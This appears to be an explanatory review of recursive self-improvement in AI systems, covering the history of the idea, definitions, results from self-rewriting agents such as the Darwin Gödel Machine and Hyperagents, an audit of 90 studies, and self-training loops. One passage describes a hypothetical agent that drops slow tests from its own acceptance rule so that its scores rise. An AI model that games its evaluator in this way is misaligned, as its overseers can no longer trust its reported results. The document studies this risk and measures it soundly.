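# Recursive self-improvement in AI: how systems change their successors, and what it costs to check the changes

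## What recursive self-improvement means and how one round works

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps to improve itself or its successor, and the improved version then helps make the next improvement. The successor can be the same program with one line of its instructions changed, or a new model that a company trains with the old one's help. The idea is about sixty years old, and for most of that time it was a thought experiment. Conitzer observes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that today's systems can program, do mathematics and work for long stretches well enough that AI companies have started to pursue recursive self-improvement.

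The argument dates to 1965, when the mathematician Irving John Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, such a machine "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

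The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credit the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising it and, plausibly, with coining it in 2001. It appears in the abstract of Yudkowsky's 2002 paper, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, as an advantage that artificial minds might have over evolved ones. He had in mind a "seed AI" that would understand its own workings and rewrite them. In his 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he predicted that a process that is good at developing other processes should either flatline or explode once someone turns it on itself, and that steady progress at a human pace is very unlikely.

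Good's conclusion needs a premise that the philosopher David Chalmers spelled out in 2010. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., 2026) quotes it as the "proportionality thesis", which holds that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This could easily be false. If each improvement makes the designer 10 per cent better but the next improvement is 20 per cent harder to find, the machines keep getting better, but more and more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues give this as one reason why even fully automated research may not lead to an explosion. The other is a bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments.

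### Models, harnesses and agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its core is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of numbers called weights. During training, a program runs the network on enormous amounts of text, measures how badly it predicts each next word, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In later stages, the model attempts tasks, and the training program makes the kind of text that led to good answers more likely. The weights normally stay fixed after that, so a model that spends a day on someone's code can't draw on that work the next morning unless something outside the model has kept a record.

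That something is usually the harness around a model. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides the harness into tools (operations the model can call, such as running a command), context (the text the model receives on each call), memory (notes for later retrieval), skills (reusable instructions for a type of task) and the code that ties these together. The model and harness together make an agent, which can read a file, run a command, look at the output and decide what to do next. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) counts a model running in a loop with tools and memory as an agent, but not a model that someone calls once.

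Developers compare agents using benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring method. In SWE-bench, a standard benchmark for software, the model receives a real codebase and bug report, and has to write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, models' scores on SWE-bench rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years.

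### One round, step by step

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains how a round works using the example of an agent that fixes bugs. The agent submits patches, which are small sets of edits to a program, and often submits them untested. The paper divides a round into four stages (diagnosis, proposal, evaluation and implementation), but it helps to treat the decision to keep a change as a separate step.

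1. Diagnose a weakness. The agent goes through records of its past work and finds that many failed patches have the same history: it never ran the tests.
2. Propose a change. It drafts a new line for its standing instructions, telling it to run the tests before submitting a patch. So far this is only a candidate.
3. Evaluate it. A copy of the agent with the new line works through coding tasks that played no part in the diagnosis. The evaluation also has to look for damage elsewhere. Perhaps the copy now waits an hour for a slow test suite after correcting a spelling mistake.
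4. Keep or reject it. If the results meet the acceptance rule, the line stays. Otherwise the agent goes back to what it was.
5. Pass it on. The next version starts work with the line already in place. It sees failures that the old version missed, so its records look different too, and those records feed the next diagnosis.

The improver diagnoses problems and proposes changes, and the evaluator scores the candidate. Either can be a program, another model, the agent itself or a person. The score used to decide which changes to keep is the development signal. Once a set of tasks has been used to choose changes, its results slightly overstate the winner's performance, so a fair check of the final agent needs held-out tasks, which nobody has used to choose changes. In this round, the model's weights stayed the same, and the only change passed to the successor was one sentence.

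### When the improver changes too

In a second version of the example, the agent changes how later models learn. Its developers train the model on records of past work, and the agent revises the rule that selects those records so that training includes more corrected examples of missed tests. It tries the new rule in a small training run and keeps it if the resulting model does better. This change affects more than an instruction would, because it applies to every model the developers later train with the rule. But the agent still develops such rules the same way, by counting failures and proposing a single fix.

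The agent can then revise the procedure it uses to find lessons. For example, it might search through several candidate rules instead of drawing one fix from a count of failures. To test whether the new procedure is better, the agent has to run whole trial rounds with it and compare the results with those of the old one, using the same starting point and total budget (a swap test). A batch of bug reports isn't enough to settle this. If the new procedure does better, the agent keeps it and uses it on the next weakness. Pu and colleagues call the process recursive at this point.

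They write the two updates like this:

$$h_{t+1} = \mathcal{A}_{B_t}(h_t, E_{t+1})$$

$$(B_{t+1}, U_{t+1}) = U_t(B_t, h_{t+1}, F_{t+1})$$

Here $t$ counts rounds and $h$ is the way the agent does its tasks, including the line about tests. $B$ stands for the choices that govern learning, such as the selection rule, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the learning process under those choices. $E$ is new experience, $F$ is feedback, and $U$ is the procedure that revises $B$. The important feature is that the current $U$ produces the next one, so $U$ appears on both sides of the second line. In most automated machine learning, $U$ never changes. Promptbreeder, a 2023 system, evolves both its task prompts and the prompts that rewrite them, but its designers fixed the scheme for evolving them, so it falls short of this standard.

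Not everyone uses that definition. Zhou and colleagues count a system as recursive if it modifies itself, keeps the modification, and uses the updated version both for later tasks and for further modifications. The agent with one new instruction could qualify. Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) is stricter, requiring the system to get "better at getting better". Yampolskiy expected such a system to escape diminishing returns, but the definition doesn't guarantee that. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) builds on Yampolskiy's classification and finds no deployed system that has convincingly improved its own capacity to improve.

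### Four kinds of change

People use "self-improvement" to mean several things, which the bug-fixing agent can illustrate. If a user reminds the agent to run the tests and it repairs its current patch, it has corrected one answer but may make the same mistake tomorrow. Adding a line to its instructions makes a lasting change. Giving it a new procedure for finding such lines changes the improver itself.

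The remaining kind of change is to the evaluator. Suppose the agent may also edit the acceptance rule, and it drops the slowest tests because they hold up its work. More patches pass and the score rises, but the patches are no better than before. Some changes to an evaluator are sensible, since tests can be wrong or too easy, but after such a change the old and new scores no longer measure the same thing. Pu and colleagues keep the acceptance criteria fixed from outside in every version of their example. Chen and colleagues treat whether the evaluator is fixed as the main dividing line in the field. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed external evaluator, while open-ended recursive self-improvement also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement and has no fixed reference point. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey study the bounded kind.

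Changes also differ in how long they last. A revised answer lasts only until the task ends, a weight adjustment made during use typically lasts for a session, and changes to the harness can accumulate indefinitely.

| What changes | What the successor inherits | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer | Nothing | Until the task ends |
| Weights, during use | Nothing, unless someone saves them | Usually one session |
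| Instructions, memory, skills | Text that the agent reads in later tasks | Until someone (or the agent) edits or deletes it |
| Harness code | New tools or control flow | Until a later version replaces it |
| Weights, in a training phase | The new numbers | As long as that model, or one trained further from it, is in use |
| Training data and selection rules | The examples and the way of choosing them | Through every training run that uses them |
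| The improver | A new way of finding and proposing changes | Every later round, until it changes again |
| The evaluator | A new standard of "better" | Every later round that relies on it |

A company that trains a model from scratch, without its predecessor's weights, can still reuse the predecessor's data, code and tests, which can pass the predecessor's mistakes on to the new model.

### Three meanings of one term

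Researchers agree that recursive self-improvement involves feedback from what AI models can do to how fast models improve, but they disagree about how much feedback the term requires. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, has published a note by two of its researchers comparing how people use the term. Andrej Karpathy, Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk apply it to any such feedback. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and Favaro and Clark reserve it for full autonomy.

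The inclusive sense has the advantage of being observable today. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* deliberately uses it to cover everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing most of it. But this sense excludes very little. Computers have helped design computers for decades, and Cunningham and colleagues say that almost any technology contributes to its own improvement.

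Favaro and Clark of Anthropic use "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and say that "we are not there yet". Clark used the term more broadly in a newsletter of the same month, which Cunningham quotes. There, Clark called full autonomy the "maximalist" version and also described a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI companies.

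Cunningham and colleagues abandoned the term for technical purposes. They ask instead whether AI progress shows self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that it speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. They tentatively calculate that feedback is currently too weak for this, though it is rising. Acceleration and autonomy can each occur without the other. A fully automated laboratory could slow down as discoveries get harder, and a laboratory with a constant human staff could accelerate.

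So the same facts can support both "it has begun" and "it is nowhere near", depending on which sense is meant. Evidence for the inclusive sense can mislead when it is used to argue for one of the others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI's growing participation in research does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process in which each cycle adds to the capacity for the next.

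### Degrees of autonomy, and the "self"

Duan and colleagues, in *The Last AI Built by Humans* (September 2026), sort systems into five levels of autonomy. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, people largely lead development at the lower levels. At higher levels, the system increasingly finds its own weaknesses and decides how to address them, until it can improve the way it improves. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on reusable skills for robots and other embodied agents, describes the bottom of the scale as executing improvements. It places its own method on the first three levels and does not claim to reach the fifth. An agent that adds a line about tests because a person told it to would be near the bottom, and one that redesigns how it finds lessons would be near the top.

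A single level for a whole project probably hides too much, though. For *ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on an open model for mathematics and search, nine core contributors used a different five-level scale to rate the autonomy of their AI agents on eleven kinds of task. Running experiments and deploying the model reached level 4. Designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms sat at level 2 and never got above 3. These are the builders' own impressions of one project, but they fit what the policy researcher Kayla Blomquist told Live Science, that responsibility shifts from humans to AI gradually and there may never be an obvious last model that humans built. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, called the idea of an AI generating better and better AIs by itself "nonsense". He would require a system to improve its own training and hardware and to test the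 results exhaustively in the real world. Few of the definitions in use require that much, but a system that met only the weaker ones would still depend on people for all of these tasks.

Bentley's objection is partly about where the system ends. Salvaggio (2026) raised that question in November in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asking what exactly the "self" is. Salvaggio argues that each loop replaces a particular human judgement with a particular automatic signal. Something has to generate that signal, and something has to be able to change it. If the loop contains only copies of one model with the same training, Salvaggio expects them to converge on the same ideas.

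*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" in a purely structural sense, to mean only that the process refers back to itself. This settles Yampolskiy's earlier question of what the word could refer to once most of the original code was gone, but someone still has to decide which parts belong to the system. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes the whole research and development system, which may include human researchers. By that definition, an AI company that uses its own models is improving itself, and its engineers are part of that self. If the system is only the bug-fixing agent, then a company supplied the model, the project's programmers supplied the tests, and the agent itself contributed only a line in its instructions.

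## Rewriting the program around a fixed model

Many systems that rewrite themselves change the harness and leave the model alone, because changing the harness takes only an edit to a few files, while changing the model's weights takes a training run. The idea of a self-rewriting program is older than language models. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described one that could replace any part of its own code if it first proved that the replacement was worth making. He named it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown in 1931 how a formal system can contain statements about itself.

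### Proof as the price of a change

A Gödel machine begins with a program that acts in the world, a second program that searches for proofs, and a list of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, its surroundings, and a utility $u$, which is the total reward the machine will collect over the rest of its life. The proof searcher works through possible rewrites and possible proofs together, looking for a theorem of this form:

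$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{switch to the new code now}] \;>\; \mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{keep the old code and go on searching}]$$

When the machine finds a proof that a rewrite is worth making, it makes the rewrite. The proof searcher is part of the code, so a rewrite can replace that too. The proof must account for the fact that the old code could find an even better rewrite later if it kept searching. So the machine must prove both that the change helps and that making it now is better than continuing to search.

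Such a theorem is rarely available. The bug-fixing agent, for example, adds a line telling itself to run the tests. To prove that the line raises its utility, a Gödel machine would need axioms covering the bug reports it will receive, the speed of every project's test suite, and what a neural network with billions of weights will write once the line is in its input. Nobody can write down the first two. The third depends on weights that the developer has, but in general the only known way to find out what the network will write is to run it on one input after another, and such tests don't amount to a proof.

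Complete axioms wouldn't be enough either. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements about programs have no proof in the system, so the machine could never find some good rewrites. A stronger theorem prover shortens the search but can't supply missing facts about the world. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, call this kind of approach impractical in real-world settings.

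Later designers kept the self-rewriting but replaced the theorem with a trial, in which they run the new version on some tasks and score it. A trial can use real bug reports, so it needs no axioms about them. But it gives direct evidence only about the tasks it includes, and much of the disagreement over these systems is about how much the results show about other tasks.

### STOP: an improver applied to its own code

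Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced one of the simplest systems of this kind, the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), in 2023. Its improver is a short program that takes as input another program and a function for scoring programs. The first version asks a language model for several rewrites of that program, scores each one, and returns the best.

Since the improver is itself a program, it can be its own input. That requires a way to score improvers, and STOP scores them by the work they turn out:

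$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,\,s)\in D} u\big(I(u,s)\big) \qquad\qquad I_{t} = I_{t-1}\big(\hat{u},\, I_{t-1}\big)$$

$D$ is a set of tasks, each with a starting program $s$ and a scoring function $u$. The first formula is the average score of the programs that improver $I$ returns across the tasks. The second defines the next improver as the result of running the current one on its own code, with $\hat{u}$ as the score. To do this, the current improver prompts the model for new versions of the improver, tries each version on the tasks, and keeps the one whose programs score highest on average. The strategies the model proposed included beam search, genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, search methods that programmers had used for decades.

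The model's weights, the tasks, their scoring functions and the caps on how often an improver may call the model or the scoring function all stay fixed. The caps stop a new improver from scoring higher just by making more calls. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) list the checks in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*: five runs, 50 unseen cases of a problem in which a program must recover a hidden rule from partly corrupted examples, and five further tasks to see whether the improver also works on them.

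*Dalek* (Xie, 2026), a paper on agents that maintain and copy themselves, reports that average performance rose from one iteration to the next with GPT-4 as the model but fell with weaker models. The loop was identical in both cases, so whether performance rose or fell depended on the model, which the loop couldn't change.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine: an archive of agents

Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues took over Schmidhuber's name and dropped his proof in the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025). It rewrites a coding agent, and the agent does the rewriting. Editing its own code is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at the benchmark should also get better at editing itself. The procedure keeps an archive of every working agent so far:

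1. Put one simple agent in the archive, along with its score.
2. Choose a parent. An agent's chances rise with its score and fall with the number of children it already has, so a middling agent that has had few descendants still gets a turn.
3. Give a language model the parent's code and the record of one of its attempts at a task, including the tests that judged the attempt. Ask for one general improvement, written up like a bug report.
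4. Have the parent edit its own code to carry out the request.
5. Test the child. On Polyglot, a benchmark of coding exercises in several programming languages, it first gets 10 tasks, and it gets another 50 only if it solves more than 40 per cent of those.
6. Add the child to the archive if it still works, even if it scored below its parent, and go back to step 2.

Keeping low-scoring child programs can help because a change that lowers the score by a few points now can make a later change possible. A loop that kept only the current best program would discard that change.

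Over 80 rounds, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on the Polyglot training subset and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. On SWE-bench, the designers reported a rise from 20 to 50 per cent, at a cost of about $22,000 for a single run. They ran two controls, one in which the first agent made all the edits and one without the archive, and both did worse. The headline scores include tasks that the search itself had used, so they are probably somewhat inflated.

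The model, the benchmark, the rule for choosing parents and the prompt in step 3 never change. Zhang and colleagues (the two papers share a first author) single out that prompt as a bottleneck. The agent can become a much better programmer, but it cannot change how the system decides what needs fixing.

### Hyperagents: an editing procedure that can be edited

The Darwin Gödel Machine also depends on its benchmark happening to test the same skill that an agent needs to edit itself. Getting better at writing poetry, for example, doesn't make an agent better at editing Python. Zhang and colleagues therefore put two agents in one program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent edits the program, including its own code. Both start out minimal. The task agent makes a single call to the model, and the meta agent receives the location of the code, the past results, the number of rounds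 left and an instruction to change any part of the code.

The system can't change the model, the evaluator, the task data, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues kept these outside the editable program to prevent the system from gaming its own tests and to make runs comparable.

On Polyglot, the system gained about as much as its predecessor, rising from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent on the full benchmark without any instructions written for coding. The more interesting experiments had it work on two other jobs in the same run. One was to predict whether machine learning conferences had accepted a paper. The other was to write reward functions, the scoring rules from which a simulated four-legged robot learns to move. Each method had 100 rounds and five separate runs, which makes 2,500 rounds across the five self-improving methods. These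 are the median scores on held-out tasks:

| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, as built for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each job | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, first meta agent makes every edit | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents, complete | 0.710 | 0.372 |
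| Existing solution written by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The starting agent scored 0.0 on paper review because, as Zhang and colleagues report, it didn't give its answers in the required format. If a benchmark has roughly equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, guessing gets about half of them right, so most of the climb from 0.0 to 0.710 could come from learning to use the right format. The two restricted versions usually failed to do even that. This is a real difference between the methods, but it is weak evidence about which one judges papers better. The existing reviewer is a more useful comparison for that, and its score of 0.630 falls inside the new system's confidence interval of 0.590 to 0.750. The new system's lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine isn't statistically significant either, although the new system reached its score without anyone adapting it.

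The meta agent made sensible edits to its own procedure. It wrote code to track scores across generations and started keeping notes. One note recorded that generation 66 accepted 94 per cent of papers and that its accuracy had dropped to 52 per cent, from 61 per cent two generations earlier, because the edit in between had overcorrected. The next change added explicit rejection thresholds. The first meta agent had no such memory, so it would have had to work out the problem again from the raw results.

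### Spending the same computation on more attempts

All these loops spend much of their budget on running candidate agents. Someone who only wants more tasks solved could instead use that budget to let the original agent try each task several times. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, point out that earlier studies of harness evolution (automatic search for a better harness) never compared the two approaches at equal budgets and reported final scores on the same tasks that had guided the search.

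The comparison used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Every method could make up to five attempts per task and started from the same bare harness, with a single tool for running commands. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged across three models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. In the first column, the agent never sees the tests and has to judge its own work. In the second, the test results guide the search, and a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts passes.

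| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Five attempts, each building on the one before | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| One harness evolved across all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| A harness revised separately for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

The evolved harness did worse than plain repetition in both columns. Without tests to learn from, it did slightly worse than no search, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3 to 69.7 per cent. With tests, the evolved harness solved 69.7 per cent of tasks in a single attempt, on average, compared with 67.6 per cent for the original, so nearly all of its apparent gain came from having five attempts.

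A better harness can still be worth developing because it is built once and then helps indefinitely, whereas extra attempts have to be run again for every new task. This advantage depends on the harness working on new tasks. Wang and colleagues evolved harnesses on 45 of the tasks, used 10 more to pick the best, and tested the winners on the remaining 34. The average score on those 34 tasks was 63.2 per cent both before and after.

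Xie's paper condenses Wang and colleagues' result to one sentence, that harness evolution "does not consistently outperform" using more computation on the tasks themselves. But Wang and colleagues also report a case where rewriting the harness clearly did better. They let the agent revise its memory, skills and tools while playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual games whose rules the player has to discover, with a limit of 2,000 actions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5, compared with 43.3 when it could only refine its play with a fixed harness. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote small utilities, such as one that compares successive frames of the game. On another set of long games the gains were smaller, 13 per cent for one model and 9 per cent for the other.

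Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the games leave a lot of room for improvement, give detailed feedback at every step, and benefit from special tools. A bare command line already suffices for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks that the models can solve at all. But each harness revision in the games served only one game, so this looks more like learning on the job than producing a generally better successor.

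Other work from the summer of 2026 mostly supports the view that a better general-purpose harness is hard to find. In *HELIX* (2026), Fan and Huang tried 64 new harnesses on 100 coding tasks. Two beat the existing harness, solving at most 52 tasks compared with its 50, and 23 solved none. Together, all 65 harnesses solved 79 tasks, but nobody could have known in advance which harness to use for each task. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) compared fixed harnesses across 12 pairings of a model with a problem and found none significantly better than a simple baseline. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026) concludes that optimising a harness is worthwhile only when the search uses far fewer resources than testing a whole population of candidates.

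The gains from evolving a harness can carry over to new tasks. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe the Mendel Gödel Machine, a 2026 system that raised its accuracy on the 60 Polyglot tasks it evolved on from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent. Its final harness also gained 10.0 and 13.3 points on two versions of SWE-bench that were not used in its evolution, though these gains are much smaller than the 42 points on Polyglot.

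### Why a better agent doesn't show a better improver

Even if a loop produces a better agent, tested on held-out tasks with a fair budget, its improver may not have got any better. To claim recursion in the stricter sense, one has to show that the later improver is better at making improvements than the earlier one was.

The record of a single run can't settle this, because the agent and the improver change together. Chen, Zhu and Zheng write $g(s, I)$ for the average gain, on an independent test, when improver $I$ works on agent $s$ with a given budget. They give an example with two agents, A and B, that both score zero. A is hard to improve and B is easy, and it makes no difference which improver does the work:

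| | Earlier improver | Later improver |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from agent A | 0.1 (observed) | 0.1 (never tried) |
| Starting from agent B | 0.8 (never tried) | 0.8 (observed) |

The two improvers are equally good, but the second looks eight times better because the run includes only the two observed cells, where the gain rises from 0.1 to 0.8. It is just as easy to miss an improver getting better, because an agent's gains shrink as it nears the top of a benchmark. More rounds of the same kind don't help, since each adds one observed cell and leaves the others empty.

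The swap test provides the missing comparison by giving identical copies of one starting agent to the earlier and later improvers. Both improvers get the same budget, and the resulting agents are then compared on a test that neither improver could use. The starting copies must be identical because, as A and B show, equal scores are not enough.

A common substitute is to run the loop twice, once with an improver that can change and once with the original improver throughout. The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents both include this kind of control. It shows whether letting the improver change improves results over a run. But after the first few rounds the two improvers are working on different agents, so the comparison doesn't isolate the improver's effect.

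### An audit of 90 studies

To measure how often researchers run the test that their claims need, Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched the preprint server arXiv on 17 October 2026 for titles and abstracts containing "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant. Of the 173 papers they found, 114 ran an improvement loop, evaluated it and claimed an improvement, and 90 of those described their own system as recursive self-improvement. An AI assistant read each paper and filled in a form about its claims and experiments. A person independently did the same for 30 randomly chosen papers, and a third reader settled the 177 disagreements, siding with the person in 174 of them. A separate human coder checked the comparisons between improvers.

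Of the 90 studies, 54 (60 per cent) tested the final system on tasks that had not been used to choose it. Only 20 (22 per cent) ran the entire loop at least twice and checked each run's outcome independently, so most of the reported successes could be the result of one lucky run. Another check, which Wang and colleagues had asked for, is to compare the loop with another use of the same budget, and 33 studies (37 per cent) did this. The true figures may be lower, because when people checked a sample of the studies, they found that 45 per cent used properly separate tasks and 14 per cent had repeated the loop and independently checked each run.

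Twenty-six of the studies claimed that the improver itself had got better. Twenty-three of them reported some related comparison, which nearly always favoured the new method. Only four ran an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with the same budget.

- STOP is one of them, and its result is mixed. The self-improved improver beat the original with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.
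- MetaRSI (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) made two copies of a released system. The original improver raised the score of its copy by 4.9 points, and the updated improver raised the other by 7.2.
- Sivia (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which learns to draw, gave its original and its learned updating procedures the same skill to revise. The learned one did better.
- MASS (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had a model and its next generation each optimise workflows for the same tasks, and the newer model did better. This result needs more caution. One model serves as agent, evaluator and optimiser in the system, and while scores from AI judges rose, two benchmarks that check answers by running code stayed flat or slipped (37.5 to 35.2 and 62.6 to 61.1).

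So three of the four favour the later improver outright. The clearest case with a stated size is MetaRSI, where the advantage is 2.3 points. A further study, AIDE² (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), also ran the test. It compared an agent that the loop had discovered with one that people had engineered, using three runs of each. They finished at 0.780 and 0.782 respectively, and the researchers called the result inconclusive.

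The auditors also applied their form to 20 well-known works on self-improvement, including Hyperagents, which isn't one of the 90 studies. They didn't count its comparison as a swap test because the version they read moved the task agent and the meta agent to a new job together. Zhang and colleagues separated the two in a version dated 3 November 2026. They took systems that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards and had them grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Every run had 50 rounds, and the meta agent couldn't edit itself during the test. The median gain was 0.0 with both original agents, 0.10 when only the evolved task agent was moved, 0.62 when only the evolved meta agent was moved, and 0.63 when both were moved.

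The last of these comparisons with the original pair is effectively a swap test, if an equal number of rounds counts as an equal budget. It also shows the largest improver gain in any of these studies. But the format problem affects this result too. The original task agent scored zero at grading because its answers were in the wrong format, and the original meta agent mostly failed to fix that in 50 rounds. The evolved meta agent is clearly much better at getting a broken agent to work, but it is less clear whether it is also better at improving one that already works. Starting from a grader that people had designed, it raised accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1 to 60.1 per cent, but Zhang and colleagues report no run in which the original meta agent started from the same grader.

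The advantage also faded with time. When Zhang and colleagues let the meta agents edit themselves and ran the system for 200 rounds, the run that started with the inherited improver reached 0.640 and the run that started with the original one reached 0.610, a difference that isn't statistically significant. The inherited improver reached roughly the same score sooner. To show that improver gains grow from one generation to the next, researchers would have to repeat the swap test over several generations at a matched budget. RSIFlow (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this. It applied the meta agents from rounds 0 to 4 to the same initial agent and found that the process helped, but it doesn't state that their budgets were equal.

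## Training a model on its own output

A rewritten harness still runs the same model. To change the model itself, developers have to train it, but the training text need not come from people. The model can write it:

1. The current model answers a set of problems, usually several times each.
2. An evaluator scores or filters the answers.
3. A training program adjusts the weights so that good answers become more likely.
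4. The updated model goes back to step 1.

Eric Zelikman and colleagues built an early version in 2022, the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR). They had multiple-choice questions with an answer key but no worked reasoning. The model wrote out its reasoning for each question, and the program kept the reasoning whenever the final answer was right. After a wrong answer, the model saw the correct one as a hint and tried to write reasoning that led to it. In symbols, where $\pi_t$ is the model in round $t$ and $v$ is 1 for a correct answer, the basic loop without hints is:

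$$D_t = \{(x,y) : y \sim \pi_t(\cdot \mid x),\; v(x,y)=1\} \qquad\qquad \pi_{t+1} = \text{Train}(\pi_0, D_t)$$

Each round restarts from the original weights, $\pi_0$, so only the text generated by the previous model carries over. On a test of everyday knowledge, the model trained this way scored 72.5 per cent, compared with 60.0 for the same model trained on answers alone and 73.0 for a model about 30 times larger. The loop stalls when the model stops solving new questions. Checking answers against a key also doesn't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess, and on a question with five options a random guess is right one time in five.

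Open-ended requests have no single correct answer to check against, so in Self-Rewarding Language Models (2024), Weizhe Yuan and colleagues had the model grade its own answers out of five, then trained it to prefer its highest-graded answer to its lowest. Chen and colleagues call this the first widely noted, truly recursive training loop, since the same training could improve both the answers and the grading. Two rounds raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 9.9 to 20.4 per cent. Its answers also more than doubled in length, and AI judges tend to favour long answers, so some of the gain may be due to length alone. The experiment ended after those two rounds, so it doesn't show where the gains would stop.

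### Why checking can teach

A model can learn from its own answers only if something separates the good ones from the bad. Checking an answer is often easier than producing a good one. For example, finding the two prime factors of a large number is hard, but multiplying them to check takes a moment. Researchers call this difference in difficulty the generation-verification gap.

Suppose a model gets 20 per cent of its answers right, and a checker accepts 95 per cent of the right answers and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker keeps 19 right ones and 8 wrong ones, so the new training data is 70 per cent correct. If the checker accepts 40 per cent of the wrong answers, the figure drops to 37 per cent. If it accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, the figure stays at 20 per cent and the model learns nothing from the filtering.

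The gap can close during training, once the model rarely makes a mistake that the checker can catch. For some tasks it may not exist. Chen and colleagues' survey cites a finding that models without outside feedback largely can't correct their own reasoning, and sometimes make it worse. Self-correction is still somewhat useful when a task has explicit constraints that the model can check one by one.

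### Reinforcement learning from checkable answers

The most widely used version of the loop is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2025) defines it as training on questions with known answers but no worked reasoning, so the model writes its own reasoning and a program rewards only the result.

In the common variant called GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt counts for as much as it beats or trails the group:

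$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, each success gets a weight of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Training then makes the successful texts more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

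The gains can be large, but they run out. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model this way in 2025, accuracy on AIME, a competition for strong school mathematicians, rose from 15.6 per cent to over 70 per cent. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights for 20 passes through a set of about 7,500 problems. After the fifth pass, its success on the training problems kept rising, from 69 to 77 per cent, but its accuracy on separate test problems stayed at about 72 per cent. The share of training that went to problems the model already solved at least seven times out of eight grew from 16 to 64 per cent.

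Other runs get worse instead of levelling off. Chen and colleagues' survey describes one study of coding models in which accuracy rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero. This happened even though the reward was a genuine check and the training used standard methods to limit how far a model drifts.

### Models that set their own problems

A fixed problem set becomes less useful for training as the model masters it. One response is to have the model write new problems, which is a form of self-play. *SPADE* (2026) traces the idea to TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the 1990s, and to AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go without any human games. The rules of a board game determine who won, but a language model that invents its own problems needs some other source of correct answers.

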